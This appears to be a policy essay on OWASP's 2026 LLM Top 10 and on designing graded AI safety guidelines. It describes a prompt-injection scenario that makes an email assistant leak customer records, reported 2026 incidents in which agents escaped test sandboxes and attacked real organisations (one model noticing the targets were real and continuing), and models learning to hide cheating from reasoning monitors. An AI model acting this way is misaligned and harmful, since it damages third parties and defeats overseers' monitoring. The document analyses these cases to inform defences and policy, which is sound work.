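For the new edition, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers, which are programs that assign each record to a category. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The project's leaders explained that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of the people who do the work.

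Incidents count for only a quarter of the ranking, so they can reorder the risks that practitioners already worry about but can hardly introduce one that practitioners overlook. Suppose OWASP took a weighted average of each entry's rank in the vote (75%) and its rank by incidents (25%). If Misinformation ranked ninth in the vote and second by incidents, its average would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, which fits its actual place, seventh. A risk ranked fourteenth in the vote would average 10.75 even if it had caused more incidents than any other, and would probably miss the list.

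The same calculation doesn't reproduce Prompt Injection's first place. Voters put it first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. If it came eleventh by incidents, its weighted average rank would be 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, which ranked closely in the vote and the incidents, would average about 2 and take first place.

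OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks. Suppose Prompt Injection scored 100 in the vote and 10 on incidents, while Sensitive Information Disclosure scored 75 and 80. The weighted totals would be 77.5 and 76.25, so a large lead in the vote could keep Prompt Injection first despite its low incident score. The leaders may instead have adjusted the result by hand, but this is less likely because ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final place.

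If Prompt Injection really fell outside the top ten by recorded incidents, at least ten other categories had more. Only nine of those can be on the list with it, so the list omits at least one category with more recorded incidents than Prompt Injection. That category might be trivial or belong in another guide, but people who build these applications would benefit from knowing what it is.

### Incidents without a denominator

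The vote is the main influence on every place on the LLM list, whereas the survey for the web Top 10 fills only two places. OWASP can calculate incidence rates for the web list because it knows how many applications the data donors tested. The LLM project has 6,639 incidents but no count of the applications that could have had one, so it can't calculate these rates.

Suppose a million chatbots produce 300 recorded cases of misinformation in a year, and 20,000 agents produce 100 recorded cases of excessive agency. Misinformation has three times as many cases, but the rate of excessive agency per agent is about 17 times the rate of misinformation per chatbot (0.5% against 0.03%). A company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs the rate, and it can't calculate that from the incident databases.

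The sources of the records also affect the ranking. A vulnerability database contains flaws in products, usually found by researchers or attackers, while a database of AI harms is likely to contain many reports of chatbots giving false information. Misinformation may therefore rank high on incidents partly because OWASP included the second kind of source, though the incidents are still real. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a critical flaw and files a ticket, which an engineer spends three hours investigating. Practitioners who focus on attackers could easily underrate a failure that doesn't need one.

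The web team had the same shortage of data when it added its note on AI-generated code to the 2025 edition. longform.social gives the note's title as "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code ('Vibe Coding')". Janca cited community feedback and professional experience as the reasons for adding it. The team left it out of the top ten and put it in a "next steps" section, with memory management failures and a lack of application resilience.

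Listing a risk without ranking it is a good way to warn readers about something experts believe in but cannot yet measure, because a rank would imply evidence. Janca's accompanying advice, that developers read and fully understand AI-generated code before they commit it, is less obvious than it looks. Reading every line takes much of the time that the tool saves, so a team might reasonably want to know which code deserves that effort. A medical panel might still be tempted to issue the advice as a good practice statement, because the opposite advice sounds careless.

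### Who pays for the lists

OWASP's generative AI project, which publishes the LLM and agentic lists, depends on sponsors, many of which sell AI security. In March, OWASP (2026) welcomed eight sponsors and noted that large security companies had bought five former ones. F5, for example, bought Calypso AI. OWASP took these purchases as a sign that its frameworks had helped shape the market, but the buyers could equally have just wanted the sponsors' AI security products. In September, OWASP (2026) announced F5 and WitnessAI as new gold sponsors, and Evoke Security and Mondoo as silver ones.

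Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, advises readers to treat Wilson's column on the new list as coming from both a project leader and a company officer. A similar arrangement was behind the 2017 dispute over the web list.

Excessive Agency is a milder case. Its rise may bring business to companies whose products control agents, but it names a flaw instead of a product, and both the vote and the incidents support its higher rank. The larger concern is how much the vote counts. If most voters work for companies that sell security, the list will tend towards risks that those companies know and can treat. A breakdown of the votes by type of employer would show whether sellers and buyers rank the risks differently. OWASP also publishes a directory of AI security products and criteria for choosing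 vendors that test AI systems by attacking them, which brings the project closer to the market than the web Top 10 is.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions. For example, a company's assistant might read incoming email and be able to look up customer records. An attacker sends a message with hidden text telling it to forward the customer list to an outside address. The assistant receives the employee's request and the attacker's text together, as one stream of words, and may follow both.

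Wilson told ReversingLabs that three years ago the problem seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers can largely avoid with enough care, but that the comparison has proved false. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending the database a fixed command separately from the user's text, so the database never treats the text as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo points out that language models have no equivalent, because instructions and data share one channel.

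OWASP's wording on prompt injection has become firmer. PID:one's *OWASP LLM01:2025* quotes the 2025 entry as saying it is "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention". The 2026 leaders assume that the model will be fooled and tell developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks.

The evidence that prompt injection deserves the top rank is weaker than the evidence that it is a real problem. OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to a "defense effect", meaning that teams fight prompt injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, since a disease can be rare because nearly everyone is vaccinated. But the same reasoning could be used to defend almost any favoured entry, because a high count would show that the risk is serious and a low count could be credited to the defences. Herley makes a similar complaint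 about security claims that no evidence can refute.

The low count could have other explanations. People recording an incident may classify it as a data leak without learning that an injected instruction caused it, which would move cases from the first entry to the second. Attackers may also have found easier methods for now. Wilson's remark that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them is also hard to reconcile with the idea that defences keep the count low, unless most of the protection comes from outside the model. OWASP could test its explanation by comparing similar companies. If it is right, those with few defences should suffer many more successful injections than those with more.

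The recommended measures fall into two groups that need different evidence. Some try to recognise an attack, for example by scanning incoming text for suspicious instructions. The others limit what a fooled model can do. Constantin summarises Wilson's version of the second approach:

- give the model read-only tools where possible;
- make its requests under the user's own limited identity;
- put a checkpoint that enforces policy between the model and other systems;
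- require human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

A filter has to hold up against an attacker who keeps trying. If it stops 99% of attempts and each new wording is an independent try, an attacker who sends 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and with 500 the chance exceeds 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a single success rate on a fixed set of attacks is still weak evidence of how a filter handles a persistent attacker. The practitioners whom ReversingLabs interviewed in 2026 all doubt that the risk can be removed, and Soroko says that each mitigation lowers the probability of a successful attack without reducing it to zero. These are expert opinions rather than results of controlled tests, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

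The argument for limiting permissions is stronger. If the email assistant has no tool for sending messages, no text it reads can make it send one. The protection follows from how the system works, as it does when an administrator removes an insecure program from a server, so a guide could reasonably recommend such a limit without a trial.

It is hard to know whether a limit on what an assistant can do is complete. An assistant that can only read may still write a link or an image address containing customer data into its answer, and if the chat window loads that address automatically, the data reaches the attacker's server. OWASP covers this problem under Improper Output Handling, which it ranks last, so a team that stops after the first few entries may leave it unfixed. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because others became more urgent,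 not because the problem got safer.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the general approach. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that each approval step makes it less capable without making it safe. He says nobody can inspect an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new every time the agent runs. He would focus instead on detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. This seems right for reversible mistakes, such as a faulty change to a test system, but it is a poor answer to a stolen customer list, because fast detection doesn't bring the data back. Permissions also apply whatever the agent decides to do, so they don't depend on inspecting its behaviour in advance.

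ReversingLabs reports that the project can now back its containment advice with evidence. The incidents support the claims that models get fooled and that agents cause damage, but they can't show how much the recommended limits reduce that damage. Measuring this requires comparing organisations that use the limits with organisations that don't. Insurers' studies of patching and multi-factor authentication provide a model, though they have selection problems.

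### Uptake in standards and sales material

OWASP says that people downloaded the 2026 edition more than 10,000 times in 48 hours and that the project has over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures measure interest, not use. There is stronger evidence of uptake for the AI Exchange, which aims to drive standards without setting one, according to OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter*.

Text from the Exchange appears to have been copied directly into formal standards. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board that the Exchange had contributed to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and to the security standard for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. His slides describe content as "adopted verbatim" by the European standards committee. He is well placed to know, since EU member states elected him co-editor of the European standard. But he also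 founded the Exchange, and these claims all come from him or his project.

This route is faster than the one the CIS Controls took into state law, where legislators had to choose the document. But because the Exchange waives copyright and attribution, a committee can copy a passage without naming its source. A reader who finds the same advice in the Exchange, a European standard and an international standard may mistake it for three independent judgments, when one small group wrote it. Standards bodies could prevent this by recording where each measure came from.

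The LLM list has a looser connection to other documents. Its 2026 edition has an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine frameworks, including NIST's and MITRE's, and gives the version of each. The mapping helps a company fit the list into its existing paperwork, but it doesn't show that the frameworks' owners have adopted the list. The law also puts less pressure on deployment. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. Constantin notes that the Act governs products, not how a customer deploys an agent, which is where much excessive agency arises.

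Vendors have quickly tied their products to the list. Akamai discusses the 2026 edition alongside its firewall for AI, and PID:one acknowledges that no prevention may be fool-proof, then offers its own detection rules. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* argues that the company whose model wrote the code should not also check it, then lists Mend.io's own checking products. The argument is reasonable even though it suits Mend.io, and the post sensibly advises listing every AI component first and asking what each can do. None of the three vendors promises full coverage of the ten risks, so this is ordinary marketing and not yet the misuse OWASP complains of with its web list.

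A promise to cover the whole list would be even less credible for AI applications. No scanner can determine whether an agent has too much freedom without information about what its owner wants it to do, and a tool would need a reliable source of truth to recognise misinformation reliably. Buyers should therefore ask which part of an entry a product addresses.

Outsiders have begun to compare the lists with actual incidents. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a searchable dataset published by the developer emmanuelgjr, assigns incidents to the 2025 LLM list, the agentic list and frameworks from NIST and MITRE. It could show which entries match many incidents and which match almost none. To find a risk that the lists omit, a researcher would have to start from the incidents that fit badly, or sort a sample into categories without first looking at OWASP's.

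### Risks that the lists leave out

The LLM list mostly protects the people who run an application and the data they hold, although OWASP (2025) describes the project's mission as covering "security and safety risks". None of the list's ten headings concerns a model that deceives its own developers, for example by behaving well in tests and differently afterwards. None concerns a user who gets a model to help with a weapon, since the application may work as its owner expected while someone else is harmed. The agentic list comes closer with an entry on rogue agents, but an agent that goes wrong in use is a different problem from a developer who can't trust the tests it passed earlier.

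The omission follows from the intended readers. Most people who build an LLM application rent the model from another company. They can't retrain it or examine its internal workings, and they see only a small part of its testing, so they are poorly placed to check it for deception. But they can control which tools the model gets and which of its actions need approval. The removal of model theft in 2025 fits this pattern, because a developer who rents a model usually has no copy to lose.

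The selection method also disadvantages risks that are unfamiliar and hard to detect. Practitioners are unlikely to vote for something they haven't met at work, and a vulnerability database won't record a model that successfully hides its intentions. The vote counts for three quarters of the score and recorded incidents for one quarter, so such a risk scores low on both. Security drafters use the forward-looking vote to make up for slow data, but this works only if the voters include people who study the risk.

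Some of the containment advice would help whether an attacker fooled the model or the model had aims of its own. For example, a model without a tool for sending email can't send any in either case. Human approval is less dependable when the model has its own aims, because the approver often relies on the model's account of what it is about to do. The advice also can't protect a developer who uses a model's answers to judge whether the model is safe.

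## How to choose between a consensus guide and a graded guideline for AI safety

OWASP writes for people who build on a model they rent, so the gravest risks fall to the few companies that train the most capable models. Those companies need guidance too, and whoever drafts it has to choose a form. The drafters could follow CIS and publish rules that practitioners agree on, or follow a medical panel and state how certain the evidence is behind each recommendation. The argument for the lighter form has four premises:

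1. Evidence about which AI safety practices work is thin.
2. It goes out of date within months, because developers keep replacing their models.
3. Developers need short instructions that somebody can check.
4. Waiting for strong evidence is itself risky.

Even if all four premises hold, practitioners who write down what they agree on now could still include grades. The case for leaving grades out also assumes that grading causes delay, and in medicine it need not. A GRADE panel can recommend a treatment on very weak evidence, provided it admits that the evidence is weak.

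### A list that rested on agreement alone

AI safety has already tried the lighter form, expert consensus. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey that invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that aim to build AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. On average, 85% of the 51 respondents agreed with each statement. A majority supported 49 of the 50 statements, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement.

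The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about fifteen seconds per statement. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons. They worded the statements abstractly on purpose, and suspect that this raised agreement. For example, one statement says that labs should "contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities". People can agree with that without deciding which capabilities count, what containment involves or how an outsider would check it.

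Agreement was also a poor guide to what would go wrong. Containment ranked 33rd of the 50, and treating a model's internal use as carefully as its public release ranked 45th. Three years later, the incidents described below happened inside developers' own tests. Respondents did support containment, which averaged 1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2, and they weren't asked what was most urgent. But none of the 50 statements covers checking whether a test environment is sealed. Respondents suggested another 50 practices, only two of which came from more than one person.

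The survey was meant as a foundation for more concrete work, and some of that work now exists. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, have each published a framework. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), these frameworks commonly name the key risks, set capability thresholds, test whether a model has reached them, and add safeguards if it has. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from sandboxed research to public release. Australia's government cyber security site has a guide called *Securing AI testing environments*.

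The closest AI safety equivalent to a CIS document came out in October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises them. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term US agencies now have to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) The practices include letting an agent connect only to addresses on a strict list, routing that traffic through a monitored gateway, and confirming that the logs, monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent after an incident. An assessor could check any of these in a day, unlike a broad instruction such as "contain dangerous models".

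According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices draw on NIST's existing guide to incident handling, its experience of testing models securely, and feedback from members of a NIST consortium. The result is still a consensus guide, and it is better than the 2023 list because it is more specific. That supports the premise about short, checkable instructions, but adding a line on the certainty of the evidence would not make any of the ten practices take longer to carry out.

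A rule that is easy to check can also mislead. For example, a rule that a model must refuse 99% of a fixed set of harmful requests is short and easy to audit. But Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model might refuse a blunt request but answer the same request spread over ten polite messages.

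### How thin the evidence is

Some AI safety evidence is easy to collect. A developer can run one model thousands of times, change a single safeguard and run it again, which no surgeon can do with a patient. It is harder to know whether the result holds for a different model.

Runs on the same model tend to give similar results, just as pupils at the same school resemble one another in a survey, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Suppose researchers test a safeguard with 1,000 runs on each of five models, and 20% of the variation in results comes from differences between the models. The usual formula divides the total number of runs by 1 + (runs per model − 1) × 0.2. Here that is 5,000 ÷ 200.8, so the 5,000 runs give about as much information as 25 independent ones. Ten times as many runs on the same five models would still be equivalent to about 25,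 while testing five more models would double the figure to 50. Even these figures are generous, because the formula treats the next model as a random draw from the same family, when it will probably be more capable than any of them. A guide should therefore list the models tested, and readers should give little weight to a large number of runs alone.

Trials with people are also possible, though slow and expensive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The comparison matters for policy because it measures what AI adds beyond internet access.

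Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

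The trial was too small to settle the main question. The expected completion rates were 19% for the internet group and 40% for the AI group, but the tasks proved much harder. With a base rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, working in a laboratory for eight weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones.

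A GRADE panel would start such a trial at high certainty because it is randomised, then probably mark it down to low for imprecision and indirectness. The evidence is thin, but there is enough to grade, and a finding of "low certainty, and probably less than a 2.6-fold increase with mid-2025 models" is still far more useful than a committee's agreement.

### How fast it ages

Hong and colleagues' trial was becoming outdated while it was still running. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in the seventh week and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the last, and the paper appeared six months after the final session. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate for newer models or for models with specialised laboratory tools.

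Evidence about what a model can do seems to go stale within months, but evidence about the people and machines around the model should last longer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026 to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A rule stating which alerts must stop an evaluation would address that failure whichever model the company tested next.

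Expert opinion goes out of date just as experiments do, but this is harder to notice. A reader of the 2023 survey cannot tell which models the respondents had in mind when they ranked containment in the lower half. An experiment names the model it tested, so readers can see that it is old. The speed of change is a good reason to give every entry an expiry date, whether it is based on a trial or a vote.

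### Whether drafters can afford to wait

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against waiting for more evidence before regulating AI. It responds to politicians, investors and academics. Members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, and the governor vetoed the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only after people understand the extra risk that AI adds to existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors take the milder position that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers want "highly committal policy".

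Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed, so requiring strong evidence leads to systematic neglect of some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers mostly study harms that are easy to measure. Industry also pays for much of the research, and tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

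The paper then separates two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to quickly adopt process rules such as incident reporting or registration of large models, because these produce the missing evidence.

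The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since Bommasani's group objects to highly committal policy and registering a model requires little commitment. Cost matters because a measure is worth taking if the probability that it prevents a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds its cost. If a check costs 1 unit and the accident would cost 1,000, drafters only have to believe that the check has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing the accident. If a pause in training costs 300 units, they have to believe the chance is more than 30%.

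The same arithmetic worries the other side, because anyone who makes the loss large enough can justify any measure, however small the probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, think estimating the probability of disaster from highly advanced AI is not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. This objection matters less for cheap measures, which are worth having under almost any estimate. The case for an expensive measure depends heavily on the probability and size of the loss, which nobody knows, so the demand for evidence has more force there.

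However, process rules take work to follow. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which seems fair when a company only has to fill in a form. But their list of fifteen goals also includes independent risk assessments, which can take months to prepare for, as New York City's tax-data inspection did. They expect that compulsory documentation, open to public and legal scrutiny, would make developers take more care. Large fines seem to have made power companies keep quiet about problems instead, so the result probably depends on how regulators treat companies that report their own.

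There is a strong case for recommending practices that take few resources without waiting for better evidence. A graded guideline can do this by publishing them now and labeling the certainty of their evidence "very low". But readers may take "very low certainty" to mean "unimportant", which would make the risks that are hardest to study look the least urgent. Drafters can reduce this danger by stating separately how bad the harm would be and how sure they are that the practice prevents it.

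### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Security lists have improved because software fails all the time, which gives their drafters thousands of recorded flaws to count. There is no comparable record of AI systems causing a catastrophe or successfully deceiving their developers, so drafters of an AI safety list can't use failure counts to rank those risks.

A clean record can also reassure people more than it should. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight, at 95% confidence. Likewise, if a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, 1,000 tests without a sign of deception are compatible with deception in up to 0.3% of similar runs.

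Supporters of the consensus model tend to underestimate how much weak feedback damages it. System administrators who agree about a setting have usually watched it work or fail on many machines, whereas experts who agree about a risk that has never materialised have no such experience and may agree only because they have read the same material. A medical panel would also have little evidence to assess. For these risks, drafters can offer reasoned judgment, but they should label it as such and specify what observation would change their minds.

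Near misses can fill part of the gap. The October 2026 practices call for developers to share them voluntarily with NIST and the NSA. If an agent escapes a test and does no damage, the incident gives some evidence of how a worse accident would likely happen, but not of how often such an escape would lead to one.

### Who would write the rules

CIS can call on thousands of volunteers, many of whom do not make the products they write about. But few people outside the leading AI developers know how those companies train and test their models, so a consensus guide to AI safety would rely heavily on the companies it is supposed to constrain.

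The 2023 survey gives mixed evidence about what developers would write into a guide. About half of the respondents worked at AGI labs, and they agreed with the 50 statements more than any other group did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 for academics. This is some evidence that developers do not oppose safety rules in general. But they agreed less than others with some rules that would have reduced their independence. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear, against 1.9 for other respondents, and 0.5 on notifying a government before releasing a model, against 1.5 for academics. Neither difference was statistically significant in so small a sample, and the anonymous replies do not commit anyone to a position.

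Finding people with no stake is hard. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen authors who asked for a high standard of evidence had company ties that their article did not disclose, including one who was a vice president at Meta. A note was later added to the article that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund Hong and colleagues' trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give the leading role to a large machine-learning conference, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top twenty contributors of papers to it in 2023.

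OWASP's 2017 dispute suggests a workable division of labour. Vendors kept supplying data after they lost control of the list. AI developers could likewise draft the practices, since they know what is feasible, while people outside the companies grade the evidence. Grading takes less inside knowledge than drafting, provided the developers share their test results. Grading also gives reasons that outsiders can dispute, whereas with a bare list they can only accept or reject the insiders' judgment.

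### What an audit requirement would do

Laws and agreements that require outside audits will increase demand for a list. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, none fully required independent risk assessments of advanced AI systems, and China, the EU and South Korea required them in part. The voluntary October 2026 practices in the United States recommend independent auditors. Auditors need criteria and tend to use the most readily available document, whatever its intended purpose, as happened with the OWASP Top 10.

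The main danger is that a law will lock in a guide's advice after it has gone out of date. American tax offices had to keep changing their passwords for years after NIST stopped recommending it, and AI practices will go out of date much faster. A legislator could reduce the risk by requiring a process, such as an independent test of containment before each high-risk evaluation, and leaving the method to a guide whose entries expire on a printed date unless someone defends them again. Expired entries would then drop out of the audit automatically. A lazy committee could let a good rule lapse, so the law should still require the outcome after the guide's entry on it expires.

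Casper and colleagues also propose letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. This would work much like a safe harbour and would reward a developer for being ahead of the others. But with only a handful of companies to compare, all of them could settle on the same modest practices and none would look careless.

### An entry on checking network isolation

The 2026 incidents show what a labelled entry could look like. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's subsequent review of 141,006 of its own test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three real organisations.

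In each case, Anthropic asked a Claude model to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional network, and told it that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. One model attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name and obtained several hundred rows from its database. Another published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one.

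The models also reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic finds the pattern encouraging because the newest model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. For drafters, the incidents show that a safeguard relying on one model's judgment may not work with another model.

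A check for open connections fits the Anthropic cases and a similar one at OpenAI that also involved Irregular, but it would not have prevented every incident of the year. It might have missed the flaw that OpenAI's models exploited to reach Hugging Face, because nobody knew about that flaw. It also does not apply to an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, where staff had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its internet controls and began monitoring tests as they run.

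Counting incidents also overstates the evidence. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three different scenarios. Either way, drafters should probably count one cause, not several independent failures. The same commentary recommends recording the exact configuration of every evaluation, so that a tester who finds a fault months later can work out which runs it affected.

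| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Practice | Before testing an agent that can attack computer systems, try every route to the internet from the machine the agent will use. Do not start until every attempt fails. |
| Rationale | An agent that cannot reach an outside system cannot damage it. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may treat real systems as part of the exercise. |
| Evidence | For making the check: good practice statement, no grade. Six of 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review led to break-ins through an open path. For the claim that a sealed environment will hold: low certainty, because OpenAI's models escaped from one. |
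| Models tested | The check tests the environment, so it applies to any model. The Anthropic incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model. |
| Drawbacks | Staff time before each test. Tests without internet access are less realistic. |
| Date | November 2026 |
| Expiry | November 2027, or immediately if an agent escapes from an environment that passed |
| Authors' interests | Developers supplied most of the evidence by reporting on themselves. Anthropic benefits if readers blame the set-up and not the model. Drafters add their own employers here. |
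| Method of checking | Someone who did not build the environment tries direct connections, name lookups, software libraries and the supplier's own systems, and compares fictional target names with real web addresses. The tester saves the results with the configuration, and repeats the check after any change. |

Checking whether hacking agents can reach the internet before testing them deserves a good practice statement because nobody could seriously advise a company to skip it. Anthropic says that checking the access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner, which is a plausible judgment in hindsight rather than a measurement. To grade the strength of the barrier too, drafters could borrow from a scheme that Coder's chief executive describes in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. It scores each layer of a sandbox from 0, where nothing enforces the limit, through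 1, where the program inside can ignore it, up to 4, where the limit is part of the structure. The score describes the mechanism, so somebody would still have to test whether fewer agents escape from higher-scoring sandboxes.

### An entry on what automated graders see

The second practice is harder to judge. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second program can read it for signs that the model plans to cheat. An automated grader scores each attempt during training, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader also reads the reasoning and takes off marks for suspicious passages, a model can improve its score either by giving up cheating or by cheating without writing the plan down.

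An invented example shows how this could mislead a developer. One copy of a model trains with a grader that sees only its answers. It cheats in 20% of test runs, and a monitor reading its reasoning catches 90% of those cases. A second copy trains with a grader that also sees the reasoning. It cheats in 10% of test runs, but the monitor catches only 30% of those cases.

| | Grader sees answers only | Grader also sees reasoning |
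|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 20% | 10% |
| Runs the monitor flags | 18% | 3% |
| Runs with undetected cheating | 2% | 7% |

Cheating has only halved, and undetected cheating has more than tripled, but the developer sees flagged runs fall from 18% to 3% and concludes that training has nearly solved the problem. Developers can test whether real models behave like this by training copies of the same model both ways, on tasks where researchers can detect cheating without reading the reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a broadly similar result in 2025. When they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating on programming tasks, it often kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention.

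However, a grader that can read the model's reasoning may catch cheating that the answer conceals, so hiding the reasoning during training gives up some useful information. Hiding it also doesn't guarantee honest reasoning, since pressure on the answers might change how the model reasons. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on monitoring models' reasoning in January 2026, which suggests that developers take the subject seriously.

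| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Practice | Do not let automated graders see a model's reasoning during training. |
| Rationale | Scoring the reasoning can teach a model to hide a plan instead of dropping it, and later monitors lose the warning. |
| Evidence | Low certainty. The mechanism is plausible and OpenAI researchers have demonstrated it, but a demonstration on one company's model may not transfer. |
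| Strength | Conditional. A developer with good evidence from its own model may reasonably choose otherwise. |
| Models tested | An OpenAI reasoning model, on programming tasks. Developers add their own results here, including results that show no effect. |
| Drawbacks | Graders miss some cheating that only the reasoning reveals. |
| Date | November 2026 |
| Expiry | May 2027, or when a developer changes how its models reason or how it trains them |
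| Authors' interests | The main evidence comes from a developer. Companies that already train this way gain if the practice becomes standard. |
| Method of checking | Insert a unique marker phrase into a sample of the reasoning, then search everything the graders received for it. Review the code that prepares the graders' input. |

The marker phrase makes the practice easy to audit, but it only shows that the reasoning did not reach the grader directly. A model could still expose its reasoning to the grader by repeating it in its final answer, so a careful assessor would also read some answers. The check also can't show whether the practice achieved its purpose, which the developer has to test by planting known cases of cheating and seeing whether the monitor still catches them.

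The two entries have nearly the same fields and look equally official, but a reader can immediately see that a company has no good excuse for skipping the isolation check, while a company that lets graders see the reasoning should explain why and might have a good reason.

### A procedure for sorting practices

Drafters don't have to pick one form for a whole guide. They can take each practice through these steps:

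1. Write the practice as an action, and name the harm it should prevent. If nobody can say how an outsider would check it, rewrite it before going further.
2. Ask whether the protection follows from how the system works, whether the cost is small, and whether the opposite advice would sound absurd. If all three answers are yes, publish the practice by consensus as a good practice statement.
3. Otherwise, ask whether researchers could measure the harm, or something close to it, within a few months. If they could, grade whatever evidence exists, list the models tested and commission the missing experiment. Publish in the meantime if the practice is cheap.
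4. If nobody can measure the harm, publish cheap and reversible practices as expert judgment. State how bad the harm would be and what observation would lead the drafters to withdraw the advice.
5. If a practice is expensive, forbids something useful or is about to become a legal duty, have people outside the affected companies grade it first. Weak evidence need not rule it out, but the panel should explain why it recommends the measure anyway.
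6. Set the expiry date by what the evidence depends on. Advice about a model's behaviour should expire with the model, and advice about staff or networks can last a year or more.

The table sorts six practices this way. Others could reasonably sort some of them differently, especially those where the cost is in dispute.

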